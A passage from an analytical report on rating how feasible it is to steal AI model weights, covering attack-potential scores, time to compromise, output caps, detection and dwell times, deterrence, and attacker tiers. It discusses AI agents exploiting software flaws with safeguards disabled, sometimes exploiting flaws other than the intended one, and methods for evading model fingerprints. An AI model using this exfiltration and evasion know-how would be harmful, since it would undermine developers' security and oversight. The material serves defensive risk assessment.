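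Even this one industry has no single procedure for rating feasibility. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies' compliance with the standard, note that it recommends three methods but does not specify exactly how to determine the rating. One alternative to attack potential uses the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws. The methods are not interchangeable, so a rating is hard to interpret without knowing which method the analyst chose.

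Experts on AI security may soon see such ratings more often. ISO/IEC (2026) lists a project to apply attack potential to technology based on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models.

### Do the points add up?

Costs in dollars can be added together because a dollar spent on staff is worth the same as a dollar spent on equipment. Points can be added in the same way only if the scale correctly weighs each resource against the others. On the Common Criteria scale, a third month of work adds 3 points, and so does using a proficient person instead of a layman. That may be about right for some attackers, but a state with hundreds of idle specialists and a deadline next month would much rather use a proficient person than take another month. The Common Criteria methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies.

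The scale also treats all times over six months alike, so an attack that takes seven months and one that takes 20 years both get 19 points for time. If a layman could carry out either with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, both would be rated "Moderate", although the 20-year attack would be useless to anyone who wants a current AI model.

Adding the points also assumes that each resource contributes separately. But a layman may be unable to use bespoke equipment at all, and an expert who can't get into the building may make no progress. The methodology describes the link between skill and equipment, but its point scale rules out an attack for lack of a single resource only when the window of opportunity is rated "none". Resources can also replace one another, since an expert may finish in a week what takes a proficient person two months. Testers are supposed to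 use the combination with the fewest points, but that may not be the one that costs a particular attacker least.

If three steps of an attack all need the same expert and the same specialized equipment, rating each step separately and adding the scores would count the same 10 points three times. ENISA forbids this and has testers rate the whole attack once. An organizer who asks experts to rate each step should therefore not add the ratings, just as they should not multiply probabilities that already include earlier steps.

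The points measure what an attack requires, regardless of what the attacker already has. Suppose copying the weights through an administrator's account takes critical knowledge (11 points), at least a month of access (10) and a proficient person (3). The total is 24, the same as for the first attack on the management computer. An outsider might need years to gain that knowledge and access, but the administrator already has both and could copy the file today.

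### Expensive or improbable?

An attack with a high total takes a lot of effort but may still be very likely to work. An agency that has the expert, equipment and access needed for the 24-point attack on the server might succeed nine times out of ten.

An attack that needs few resources can also be very unlikely to work. The Common Criteria methodology gives the example of an attacker guessing a numerical password at a terminal. The system's rules allow 5,026 four-digit numbers, and the attacker can try one a minute, so finding the right one takes about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this with ordinary equipment, and the example gives the attack a total of 1 point.

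A single guess takes almost no effort and has a 1 in 5,026 chance of success. After a full day of guessing, the chance is about 29 percent, and the time still scores 0 points. After 84 hours, success is certain, and the time scores 1 point. The scale therefore gives nearly the same score to an attack that will almost certainly fail and one that is certain to succeed. The Common Criteria model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely luck, although testers may change a rating because of luck.

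Even this official example is hard to reproduce from the tables. It describes access to the terminal as "easy", which should add a second point. It also treats the total as too low for a rating, although the "Basic" rating starts at 0 points.

The method's main advantage is that testers can check a rating by trying the attack in a laboratory and recording how long it took and what equipment they needed. Nobody can run 100 state operations against an AI company to see how many succeed. But a laboratory usually tests one product, while an attacker can choose among a company's servers, employees, suppliers and buildings. Even if a server earns an excellent rating, an attacker may be able to steal the weights for less by bribing someone. The methodology also warns that weaknesses that are each hard to exploit alone may be easier to exploit together.

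To turn effort into a probability, an organizer also needs to know who has the resources and who would use them. Suppose 20 groups want a company's weights and would commit the resources for the server attack if they had them, but only three do. If each of those three would succeed 90 percent of the time and the others would always fail, a group picked at random has a 13.5 percent chance of success. On RAND's scale, the randomly picked group's chance rates a 1 and the chance for any of the three rates a 5, although the attack's total is 24 points for every group.

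## Time to compromise

Elapsed time is one of the five factors in the Common Criteria's attack potential, but some researchers use time alone to measure how secure a system is. Time to compromise is the time an attacker of stated skill needs to reach a stated goal in a stated system. A company can compare an estimate in months with how long new defenses take to build or how soon its next model comes out. But experts can give very different times for the same operation unless they agree on when timing starts and stops, how skilled the attacker is, and whether to count working hours or calendar time.

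### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose a state agency decides to steal a two-terabyte model. The lengths of the first three stages below are invented. The last follows from a limit RAND recommends for SL5, explained later in this section.

| Stage | Length | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, such as studying the company and building tools | 3 months | 3 months |
| From the first attempt to the first entry into a company computer | 1 month | 4 months |
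| From the first entry to the server that holds the weights | 4 months | 8 months |
| Copying the weights out | 40 months | 48 months |

Experts will say one month if they measure from the first attempt until the first entry, but four years if they measure from the agency's decision to steal the weights until the last byte arrives.

Experts who draw on published statistics may leave out an attacker's preparation time without noticing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) counts preparation as part of an attacker's "time horizon", but dwell time, which security firms often publish, covers only the days between a break-in and its detection.

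Working time also differs from calendar time. If six specialists work full time for the first four months, they put in 24 months of work, so one expert might say "four months" and another "two years". Working time is closer to a measure of effort, while calendar time determines whether the agency can meet a deadline.

### From times to probabilities

"How long would it take?" and "What is the chance within a year?" are questions about the same curve, which shows how the chance of success rises as the attacker gets more time. The simplest version assumes a constant rate, meaning that an attacker who hasn't succeeded yet has the same chance of succeeding in each new month:

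P(success within time t) = 1 − e^(−t/M)

Here M is the mean time to compromise and e is about 2.718.

| Mean time | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% | 99.8% |
| 2 years | 39% | 78% |
| 4.5 years | 20% | 49% |
| 10 years | 10% | 26% |

An expert who says "four and a half years on average" therefore agrees with one who says "20 percent within a year". The conversion from a probability to a mean is:

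M = −t / ln(1 − P)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50 percent chance within a year, for example, corresponds to a mean of about 17 months.

The length of the operation also affects RAND's feasibility scores. If the mean time to compromise is 4.5 years, an operation limited to one year is on the border between a 1 and a 2, while one limited to three years scores a 3.

The expert also has to say what kind of average they mean. If "two years" is the mean, the chance of success within a year is 39 percent. If it is the median, the point by which half of such operations would have succeeded, the chance is 29 percent.

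A constant rate is a poor assumption when one stage has a fixed length. For the state agency above, a constant rate with a mean of 48 months would give a 22 percent chance of success within a year, but the true chance is zero because copying alone takes 40 months.

### Operations that never succeed

*Time-dependent analysis of attacks* (2014) states the assumption behind such curves, that attackers can compromise any system given enough time. But real attackers run out of money, lose interest or find that the only way in has closed.

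Suppose 40 percent of operations eventually succeed, taking six months on average, and the rest never do. Someone who studies only the successful ones will find a mean of six months, which the formula converts into an 86 percent chance within a year. The correct calculation includes the share that ever succeed, a:

P(success within time t) = a × (1 − e^(−t/M))

If *a* is 40 percent, the chance within a year is about 35 percent. It never rises above 40 percent, however long the attackers keep trying.

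These operations have no finite mean time to compromise, because some never succeed. There is no median either, since fewer than half succeed. An expert who has to name an average must either ignore the failures or make up a time for them. The organizer can instead ask when the chance of success would reach 10, 25 and 50 percent. In this example, it reaches 10 percent in just under two months and 25 percent in about six months, but never reaches 50 percent.

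### Experiments, models and records

Some of the earliest measurements come from Sweden. Jonsson and Olovsson's *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) used data from experiments in which people attacked real computer systems. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes how undergraduates attacked a network of computers while the researchers continuously recorded their actions.

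The researchers suggested that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still learning the system and succeed only by luck. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. During the standard phase, the times between break-ins fitted the constant-rate curve. This supports the simple formula, but the evidence comes from students using known methods, and a thief facing a well-defended weight server may spend most of the time in the innovative phase.

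A later model gives times for attackers of different skill. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, studied an industrial control system for the Idaho National Laboratory. Their clock stops when the attacker gains a stated level of control over one computer. They distinguish three situations:

- The attacker already has a working exploit for one of the computer's known flaws. This takes one day on average.
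- The computer has known flaws, but the attacker has to find or write an exploit. Each flaw the attacker tries takes 5.8 days, the average time at that point between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of an exploit.
- The attacker can't use any known flaw and has to discover a new one or wait for somebody else to. New flaws appear about 30 days apart.

The overall estimate is an average of the times, weighted by the probability of each situation. An expert attacking a computer with 19 known flaws has about a 60 percent chance of already owning a suitable exploit, and can always write one if not. The mean time is therefore 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. The researchers repeated the calculation for four levels of skill and for a more secure version of the computer.

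| Attacker | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

Fixing eight of the 19 flaws delays the expert by less than a day, while fixing all 19 adds 18 days. The attacker's skill matters even more, so two people who agree about the computer could give answers of three days and eight weeks because they have different attackers in mind.

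These numbers look more precise than they are. McQueen and colleagues say that nobody has validated the estimates. The share of flaws that each type of attacker can exploit, from 15 percent for novices to 100 percent for experts, comes from one team member's judgment of 20 flaws. The one-day figure comes partly from the Swedish experiments, in which teams of two took about four hours on average. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was the total or the time per person, so they "somewhat arbitrarily" chose eight hours. The model then combines this eight-hour working day with calendar days from other sources.

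The 21-day estimate for an expert facing no known flaws also depends on a questionable assumption, that the attacker starts halfway between two discoveries and so waits only about 15 days for the next flaw. The researchers also assume that discoveries happen at a constant rate, which makes the average wait the full 30 days no matter when the attacker starts, so the total should be 36 days. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* revises the model to address mathematical and methodological shortcomings. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt adapt it to industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*.

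The largest test of the constant-rate assumption is Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), which analyzed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The constant-rate curve fitted poorly. A Pareto distribution, in which many times are short and a few are extremely long, fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion better. Later intrusions on the same computer tended to come faster.

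A mixture of easy and hard targets can produce this pattern. Suppose half of all computers have a mean time to compromise of two months and the other half have a mean of 40 months. Attackers will compromise about 63 percent of them in the first year. Almost all the survivors are hard targets, so attackers will compromise only about 26 percent of the survivors in the second year. An expert who assumes a constant rate based on the overall mean of 21 months would estimate 44 percent for each year.

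Holm's data measure how long a computer goes without a detected intrusion, not how long an attacker works on it. They also leave out intrusions that nobody noticed.

### How AI has changed the times

Attackers now exploit new flaws much sooner than they did a few years ago. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers measured an average "time to exploit" of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. They count from the day the software's maker releases a patch, so a negative figure means that attackers, on average, exploited flaws before that day. These figures aren't comparable with McQueen and colleagues' 5.8 days, which is measured from when someone announces a flaw to when an exploit is available.

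AI may not explain much of the change up to 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, writes that most successful break-ins that year still came from human and systemic failures. The report also gives the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This happened because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in.

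Evidence from 2026 points more clearly to AI. In *ExploitGym* (2026), researchers gave AI agents real software flaws to exploit and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120. Agents sometimes found and exploited a different flaw from the intended one. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the flaws AI discovers are also more likely to let attackers run code on a computer remotely.

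*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that the security firm GreyNoise investigated. In August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a widely used print-management server. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for two flaws and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The time to compromise was 26 seconds measured from the launch of the main campaign, under four hours measured from an empty workspace, or about four days measured from the announcement of the flaws.

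For some flaws, the time to compromise can start before the flaw is announced. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents, given a rough idea of the flaw, found an exploit before a public patch existed.

McQueen and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of which of these changes matter most. If AI cut the time needed to write an exploit from 5.8 days to four hours, an expert attacking a system with no known flaws would save less than six of the 21 days, because most of that time is spent waiting for a new flaw. If AI also made new flaws appear ten times as often, the total would drop to less than two days. If AI only gave a novice an expert's abilities, the novice's time would drop from 193 days to 21.

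But the print-server campaign hit 395 organizations, and its operator could take whichever ones were compromised first. A thief who wants one company's weights doesn't have that choice. Faster exploits also don't speed up the copying if the company limits how much data can leave.

### Copying the weights

Attackers usually steal ordinary business data quickly. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported that the average time to get data out fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024, with many thefts taking less than an hour. Weights are much larger than most stolen files, and RAND recommends strict limits on the data that can leave the systems holding them.

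One of RAND's two options for SL5 is to store the weights in a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network per month, counting every form of communication. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 / 50 = 40 months to transfer out. RAND also gives example limits for SL3 and SL4, as shares of the weights' size. The table applies all three limits to a two-terabyte model and to a copy one-tenth the size.

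| Example limit | Data allowed out per year | Full-size copy | One-tenth-size copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 percent of the weights' size per year | 20 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5 percent of the weights' size per year | 100 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB per month | 600 GB | 40 months | 4 months |

The SL5 limit covers more than the others, although it looks the loosest. The SL3 limit applies only to one way of working with the weights, and the SL4 limit only to continuous connections such as network cables. The SL5 limit also includes disks and printed documents, and a company at SL5 has to meet the SL4 limit as well. The 40-month figure therefore assumes that a thief can use the whole monthly allowance, including any data that leaves on disks.

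It also assumes that the thief needs the full file. RAND advises companies to plan for copies with only four bits per weight, because such models still work fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits, this cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the time to ten months. Many models consist of specialized parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A four-bit copy of that quarter would take two and a half months. To allow for such shortcuts, RAND suggests treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size when setting limits.

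A thief who has to leave room for legitimate traffic will need longer. If the company's researchers use 40 of the 50 gigabytes each month, only ten are left, and stealing the full file takes almost 17 years.

A thief may also have other ways to get the weights out. RAND exempts the sealed hardware used to move weights from the isolated network to the machines that serve customers, so a thief who could open one of those devices wouldn't have to wait. Carrying the weights out can be even faster. RAND wants several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the storage devices involved to hold at most a hundredth of the weights. But guards can't enforce either rule on a portable drive they miss. At 500 megabytes per second, someone could copy two terabytes onto a drive in a little over an hour and carry it out the same day.

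RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of this disagreement could come from some experts measuring the time until attackers first get in and others the time until they finish copying the weights. For the state agency above, the 50-gigabyte limit doesn't change the time to first entry, which is still four months after the decision. But the whole operation takes 48 months with the limit and would take less than nine without it, at a copying speed of one megabyte per second, so the limit adds more than three years.

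### Whether the model is still worth having

RAND notes that slow copying reduces the "feasibility or usefulness" of a theft. Feasibility and usefulness are different, because a thief who finishes after four years has still stolen the weights, but newer models may have made them almost worthless by then.

Suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to the state agency today and lose half their value every year. A full-size copy that arrives after 48 months is worth $125 million. If the agency instead takes a one-tenth-size copy that works as well, the operation takes 12 months and the copy is worth $1 billion. With a 30 percent chance of success, the expected value is $37.5 million for the full-size copy and $300 million for the smaller one, so only the smaller copy justifies an operation that costs $50 million.

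Weights lose value at different rates for different attackers. A rival developer that wants to catch up loses most of the benefit of stealing weights once its own models are as good. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards may settle for an old one, until someone publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download.

The developer may also replace the model while the thief is still copying it. At 50 gigabytes per month, the thief has 30 percent of a two-terabyte file after a year. If the developer then retrains the model, pieces of the old version won't work with pieces of the new one. The thief can start again with the new version or, if the old file is still there, keep copying the outdated one.

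Experts who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a theft that ends in the fourth year counts as a success. Setting a deadline removes this disagreement. If the agency has 18 months from its decision, even the most skilled intruders can't steal a full-size copy in time at 50 gigabytes per month, but a copy one-tenth the size could arrive six months early.

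## The chance of being detected

A slow theft gives the company more time to notice, so an expert may call an attack infeasible because the attacker "would get caught". Getting caught can mean any of four events.

| Event | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time | The company discovers the operation before a usable copy of the weights has left | The company can still prevent the theft |
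| Noticed afterward | The company learns that a copy has already left | It can close the route, but it can't get the weights back |
| Attributed | Investigators work out who was responsible | The attacker may face arrest, sanctions or military retaliation |
| Made public | The culprit's name becomes widely known | The victim's government may come under pressure to respond |

Suppose state agencies mount 100 operations to steal weights from AI companies. The companies notice 40 in time to stop them and another 30 after the weights have left. Investigators identify the culprit in 20 cases, and eight of those become public. The "chance of detection" is then 40, 30, 20 or 8 percent, depending on which of these outcomes an expert counts as detection, or 70 percent if the expert counts every operation the companies notice.

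A company that wants to prevent theft should care most about the 40 percent. An agency that fears retaliation will care more about the 20 percent, which can include failed operations. The agency can tolerate discovery of an operation as long as nobody learns who was behind it.

RAND points out that a recruiter offering an employee a bribe can pretend to work for anyone, such as a group that shares the employee's ideals. If the employee reports the approach, the company learns that someone is after its weights but may blame the wrong country.

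Companies also need different measures to detect a theft in progress and to trace leaked know-how. RAND's list for SL3 includes automated systems that flag unusual activity, which can expose a thief in time to stop the theft. For know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "canary traps", or deliberate misinformation, at the fourth level. If each team receives a slightly different false detail, the company can tell which team a leaked document came from, but only after the leak.

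### A race against discovery

Detection can stop an operation that is already under way. Suppose an intruder needs 60 days on average to finish stealing the weights, and the company needs 20 days on average to discover the break-in, which ends the operation at once. If both happen at constant rates, then:

P(theft finishes first) = D / (D + T)

Here D is the mean time to discovery and T is the mean time to finish. The intruder's chance of finishing before being discovered is 20 / 80, or 25 percent. On any given day, discovery is three times as likely as completion, so discovery comes first three times out of four. An expert who thinks only about the intruder's skill might say nearly 100 percent, because this intruder would always finish if nobody interfered.

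The formula overestimates the chance of success when a theft takes a fixed amount of time. It assumes that thefts are completed at a constant rate, so a few intruders finish within days. If a cap on outgoing data makes every theft take exactly 60 days, the chance that nobody notices in that time is e^(−60/20), or about 5 percent.

But the formula underestimates the thief's chance of success if the company reacts slowly. In the original example, that chance rises from 25 to 31 percent if the company needs five days after discovering the thief to shut them out.

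Intruders can also trade speed for stealth. Suppose this one copied faster and could finish in 30 days on average, but the extra traffic cut the average time to discovery to five days. Its chance of success would fall to 14 percent. If it instead worked slowly, needing 120 days on average but staying hidden for 80, its chance would be 40 percent. Two experts who agree about the company's alarms could therefore give different answers because they assume the intruder works at different speeds.

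### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Twenty days is close to what investigators find. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, from break-in to discovery, of 14 days for the break-ins the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. If discovery happens at a constant rate, a median of 14 days corresponds to a mean of 14 / ln 2, or about 20 days.

Intruders who try to stay hidden go undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in, the average was 393 days. Kutscher explains that intruders install it on network equipment that can't run ordinary security tools.

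The table applies the race formula to a thief who needs 60 days on average.

| Type of intrusion | Reported dwell time | Mean used in the formula | Chance that the theft finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | Median of 14 days | 20 days | 25% |
| Espionage | Median of 122 days | 176 days | 75% |
| BRICKSTORM | Mean of 393 days | 393 days | 87% |

Two experts who agree about how long the theft takes could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of three if one is thinking of ordinary criminals and the other of spies.

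A cap on outgoing data gives defenders more time to detect a theft. At RAND's SL5 limit, copying a two-terabyte model takes 40 months. If spies' dwell time averages 176 days, a spy has only about a one in 1,000 chance of staying hidden for all 40 months. Copying a model one-tenth the size takes four months, about the median dwell time for espionage, so roughly half of spies would finish unnoticed if they started copying on the day they broke in. A company at SL5 would presumably watch its network more closely than Mandiant's typical client, which would lower both chances.

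### Why dwell times look too short

Mandiant can measure dwell time only for intrusions that someone discovered. Suppose victims discover 60 of every 100 intrusions, after a median of 14 days, and never discover the other 40. The median for all 100 is then about 36 days. A thief who needs 60 days on average to steal the weights would finish before being discovered 25 percent of the time in the first group and always in the second, so the overall chance of success is 55 percent.

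Long intrusions also enter the statistics later. An intrusion that began in mid-December 2025 and stays hidden for 393 days won't be counted until January 2027. If break-ins are becoming more common, each year's figures will therefore overrepresent short intrusions.

Even after investigators discover an intrusion, they may not know when it began. Mandiant warns that companies typically keep activity logs for only 90 days, and that some intruders erase them. If investigators must date the intrusion from the earliest surviving trace, one that lasted a year can appear to have lasted three months.

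Some intruders also reveal themselves on purpose. In 2025, companies found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, heard from outsiders in 34 percent, and heard from the attackers in 14 percent. For ransomware, the attackers told them in 44 percent of cases, because a criminal who wants a ransom has to get in touch. Someone who steals weights to use them in secret has no reason to, and including the ransomware cases makes the typical intruder look easier to find.

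Companies that catch an intruder within minutes rarely need to hire outside investigators, so Mandiant may see few of the quickest discoveries, which probably biases its detection times upward. For state operations, though, the true times are probably longer than Mandiant's. RAND writes that most intrusions by the most capable and persistent groups go undiscovered for years.

Dwell time can rise even when defenses are not getting worse. Mandiant attributes the latest increase largely to its many espionage and North Korean cases. A company that finds a spy after two years also raises the average, even though it is better off than a company that never looks.

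### Attackers who fear exposure

The risk of detection can also deter an attacker from starting an operation. Suppose two equally skilled state agencies each have a 25 percent chance of stealing weights worth $2 billion to that agency. Each operation costs $50 million, and investigators have a 40 percent chance of identifying the agency, whether or not the theft succeeds.

| | Agency that accepts exposure | Agency that fears exposure |
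|---|---|---|
| Loss if identified | $100 million | $3 billion |
| Expected gain | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected cost | $90 million | $1.25 billion |
| Goes ahead? | Yes | No |

The first agency might belong to a country already under heavy sanctions, while the second might belong to one that depends on trade with the victim's country. An expert who estimates only the chance that an attempt would succeed will say 25 percent for both. An expert who also considers whether each agency would go ahead will say 25 percent for the first and zero for the second.

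The two agencies also respond to different defenses. The second would go ahead if the chance of identification fell below 15 percent, so the company's safety from it depends on whether investigators can identify the culprit. The first would go ahead even if it were certain to be identified, so to deter it the company would have to make the theft much less likely to succeed. If the thief still needs 60 days on average, the company would have to discover intruders in less than three days.

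*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) describes the same two approaches in a scenario where one state considers a cyberattack on another's power grids and ports. "Deterrence by punishment" means threatening a response, while "deterrence by denial" means making the attack harder and more expensive. Before deciding, the attacker examines how well the defender can detect and attribute an attack. It still attacks some countries that tried to deter it.

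An attacker can only respond to defenses it knows about. A secret alarm may catch intruders, but it won't deter them. An expert who knows about the alarm may therefore wrongly assume that it would deter an attacker.

AI could raise or lower the risk of exposure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers often expect to be able to claim innocence, which makes them harder to deter. AI might help investigators by working through large amounts of evidence, but attribution could become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or if AI can imitate another group's style.

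### Exposure in RAND's scores

RAND's scores include this kind of deterrence, since an attacker who backs out counts as a failure. The effect is largest for methods that are hard to hide. RAND describes a military takeover of a data center as "not too difficult" for a state, which has soldiers trained for much harder targets, but expects it to bring enormous costs and significant retaliation. An armed break-in is also easier to trace than a quiet one, because the attackers need training and resources that often connect them to their sponsor.

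Suppose soldiers who tried to seize a data center would succeed 90 percent of the time. An expert who ignored whether a state would be willing to try would give military takeover a 5 for both standard and top-priority state operations. RAND gave it a 1 for standard operations and a 2 for top-priority ones. With a 90 percent success rate, those scores imply that the chance of a state trying is at most 22 percent in a standard operation and 22 to 44 percent in a top-priority one.

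An expert who considers willingness may rate a takeover 1, which counts as infeasible under RAND's rule, even though RAND considers a takeover fairly easy for a state to carry out.

Armed break-ins scored a 2 for standard state operations and a 4 for top-priority ones. The top-priority teams may be better at breaking in, or their governments may accept more risk.

Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country wants to take the weights covertly, but its definition of a successful attack doesn't require the theft to stay secret. Suppose two experts agree that an agency has a 70 percent chance of copying the weights, and that the company would later notice half of those thefts. An expert who counts every theft will give a score of 4, while one who counts only the thefts that stay secret will estimate 35 percent and give a 2.

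A company's own government may have less need for secrecy. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder than its analysis implies for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

The 2026 study mixes similar ideas. When the researchers sorted the experts' comments by topic, they defined military takeover as a "low-probability, high-impact" scenario, which describes how likely a takeover is to happen rather than how likely it is to work.

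### Recognizing a stolen model

A developer can still discover a theft it didn't notice at the time when someone uses the stolen model. If the thief offers the model to the public, the developer can send it questions and check whether the answers match those of its own model. Some developers prepare for this by giving their model a "fingerprint", such as an unusual answer to a secret question.

Such checks have exposed at least one copied model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, mention Llama3-V, a 2024 model derived from another team's openly available model without proper credit. Outsiders compared the two models' answers, and the resulting criticism led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

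A thief who expects the check can often defeat it. Nasery and colleagues acted as a hostile host and tested ten fingerprinting methods. They evaded every check for eight of the methods, 94 percent for another and 65 percent for the last. A 65 percent evasion rate would still be risky for a thief, because the developer can check repeatedly. If the checks were independent, ten of them would expose the model about 99 percent of the time.

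Fingerprints can also make a model worse. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a model to slightly favor certain words in one kind of text, such as French, so that a statistical pattern builds up over many answers. When they applied an earlier version of the method to a small Llama model, its accuracy on a set of French tests fell only from 64 to 61 percent, but an AI judge's average rating of its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Weaker fingerprints did less damage, but the weakest one was too faint to detect reliably. The researchers got better results by training the model to favor only words it was already close to choosing.

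All these methods require the developer to find the stolen model and send it questions. That is impossible if an intelligence agency runs the model on its own isolated computers. A match also doesn't identify the thief, because whoever is offering the model may have bought it from someone else.

Recognition is therefore a bigger risk for a gang that wants to sell public access than for an agency that wants the model for its own analysts. An expert asked whether either could steal the weights "without detection" might reasonably say no for the gang and yes for the agency, even if both would break in the same way.

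## Attacker tiers and the range inside each tier

"A gang" and "an agency" each cover a wide range of attackers, so experts who use these words may be picturing very different attackers. RAND's five operational capacities narrow the range by specifying how many people an operation has, how long they work, what they can spend and what they start with. The table condenses the 2024 definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced in the 2026 study.

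| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the company |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | For the professionals, major hacking infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
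| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

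Each row is a benchmark, and the tier covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" it. This sets a rough upper limit but no lower one. RAND adds that each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it. Under a literal reading, an OC4 operation could be anything from an amateur guessing passwords to 100 specialists working for a year. Experts will probably picture something near the upper limit, but the definition doesn't specify how near.

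The budget limits are also far apart, rising tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A $100 million operation costs ten times OC4's budget but only a tenth of OC5's. Armed break-ins, for example, scored a 2 for OC4 and a 4 for OC5, so an expert might give the $100 million operation a 30 percent or a 70 percent chance, depending on which tier it seems closer to.

Few countries could afford OC5's full budget. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, apparently per year. A billion-dollar operation spread over four years would take about a third to two-thirds of that annual spending. Some experts will therefore exclude North Korea from OC5, while others will include it because its most important operations are among the best in the world.

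It is also unclear whether the budget includes wages. At $20,000 a month each, 100 specialists would cost $24 million a year, more than twice the OC4 limit. An expert who counts wages might picture about 40 specialists with no money left for tools or bribes, while one who assumes that the state pays its staff separately will picture all 100, with the full $10 million left for other expenses.

OC3 is the most mixed tier. It can include both a foreign gang with ten skilled hackers but no inside access and a senior researcher who has access to the weights but no hacking skills. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes the measures against both. This grouping is sensible for planning protections, but an expert asked about "OC3" has to consider two very different attackers.

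The grouping can also mislead companies about insiders. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 addresses, and warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company might miss this and assume that, because SL2 is meant to stop a capable professional working alone, it also stops a single employee with less skill.

### Operations, not attackers

The tiers classify operations, so the same attacker can appear in several of them. An experienced hacker who attacks thousands of companies at random is running an OC1 operation. A capable group runs an OC2 operation when it attacks a low-priority target, and an OC3 operation when it assigns ten people to an attack for months. A leading state's routine operations are OC4, and only its few top-priority operations are OC5.

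A state can also run a cheap operation. Suppose an intelligence agency spends $5,000 on a batch of deceptive emails. If the emails contain ordinary malware, this is roughly an OC2 operation. If they contain a $2 million tool the agency already owns, the marginal cost is still $5,000, but no lone professional could match the operation.

A leading state can mount 100 or more OC4 operations each year, so asking whether the state could steal the weights is different from asking whether a single OC4 operation could. If each operation were full size, together they would occupy at least 10,000 people and cost at least $1 billion. A large state could supply both. RAND notes that the FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

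RAND warns that the tiers' titles are only examples and that the definitions take precedence, but it is easy to think of the tiers as types of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their workshop and interview notes using a list that describes OC4 as "state-supported or advanced actors" and gives "nation-state attacks" as an example of OC5, although under the definitions most attacks by leading states are OC4. The list was a tool for the researchers, and the experts may never have seen it. But if people who know the definitions well abbreviate them like this, an expert with hundreds of ratings to fill in may do the same.

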